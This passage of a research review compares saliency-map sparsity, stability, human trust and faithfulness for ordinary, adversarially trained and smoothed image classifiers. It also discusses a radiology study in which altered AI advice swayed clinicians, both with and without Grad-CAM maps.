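Here $G$ is a fixed Gaussian filter that blends each value with its eight neighbours, and $\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}$ is a learned step that mixes the feature maps at each position separately. The block adds a smoothed copy of the signal to the original. If the filter weighted all nine positions equally and the learned step left its input unchanged, a uniform region of strength 1 would become 2, and an isolated spike of strength 1 would become about 1.11. The block therefore strengthens broad patterns relative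 to fine ones without removing the fine ones.

The researchers tested plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on three image sets: FMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same score and close to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero score. The table gives the results for plain gradients. Lower values are better for relative output stability.

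| Images | Gini: ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing | Output stability: ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing kept nearly all of the added sparsity. It also recovered about two thirds of the lost output stability on FMNIST and four fifths on ImageNette, but only a twentieth on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still had the best output stability on all three datasets. The filter's position also mattered. On CIFAR-10, placing it after the second or third block made output stability slightly worse than using no filter.

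Adding smoothing to adversarial training also made the maps of clean and noisy images more similar, as measured by SSIM, than adversarial training alone did. Bhusal and colleagues tested this with random noise that left the label unchanged, not with an attack on the map. The ImageNette networks were also barely robust. Adversarial training with smoothing raised accuracy under PGD only from 1.6% to 13.5%, and it cut clean accuracy from 96.3% to 66.6%.

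### Trust and faithfulness

Bhusal and colleagues then showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three networks for ten FMNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which network had produced which map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it led them to trust the classification.

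| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training produced almost all of the gain in trust, and smoothing added only 0.06 points. Smoothing did more for sufficiency. When the students compared the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's map and 15% chose the ordinary network's.

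Faithfulness did not rise in step with trust. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with positive masking, where a larger fall in the model's output gives a higher score. On FMNIST, the three networks scored almost the same, at 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23. On CIFAR-10, faithfulness rose from 0.20 to 0.23 with adversarial training and to 0.24 with smoothing. The trust ratings combine both sets of images, so we can't tell whether trust rose less on FMNIST.

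The students could see whether a map was tidy and covered the object, but not whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful map would highlight the corner and give a doctor reason to distrust the diagnosis. A doctor would be more likely to trust a map that highlighted the lungs, even though it would misrepresent what the network relied on.

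The students also trusted the adversarially trained network's classifications more, although that network was right on 80.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images and the ordinary network on 90.9%. Their preference would have been justified under PGD, which reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 54.3% and the ordinary network's to 4.8%.

### Decisions made with a map

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that tested what doctors decide when they have a map, which ratings don't show. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations in sessions at least a month apart, first without help, then with an AI recommendation, and finally with a recommendation and a Grad-CAM map. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious the image looks.

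When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without a map and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. When they saw it afterwards, they wrongly revised a correct first reading in 61 of 180 cases without a map and 31 of 180 with one. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because the session with maps always came last.

The researchers altered the recommendations, and the report mentions no attack on the maps. If the maps still explained the AI's original output, the radiologists could have spotted bad advice because it didn't match the map. An attacker who controlled both could remove that mismatch, as ADV² does when it gives a wrong label a normal-looking map. The benefit that Pesapane and colleagues measured might then shrink or turn into harm. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024)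 gives some reason to expect harm. It describes a study in which physicians seemed to rely too much on AI when it pointed to a specific area of an X-ray.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, 2021) studied human readers with attacked medical images, but not with maps changed by an attack. One web search and one PubMed search found no study in which clinicians made decisions using such maps, and none of the experiments above measured how the maps affect those decisions.
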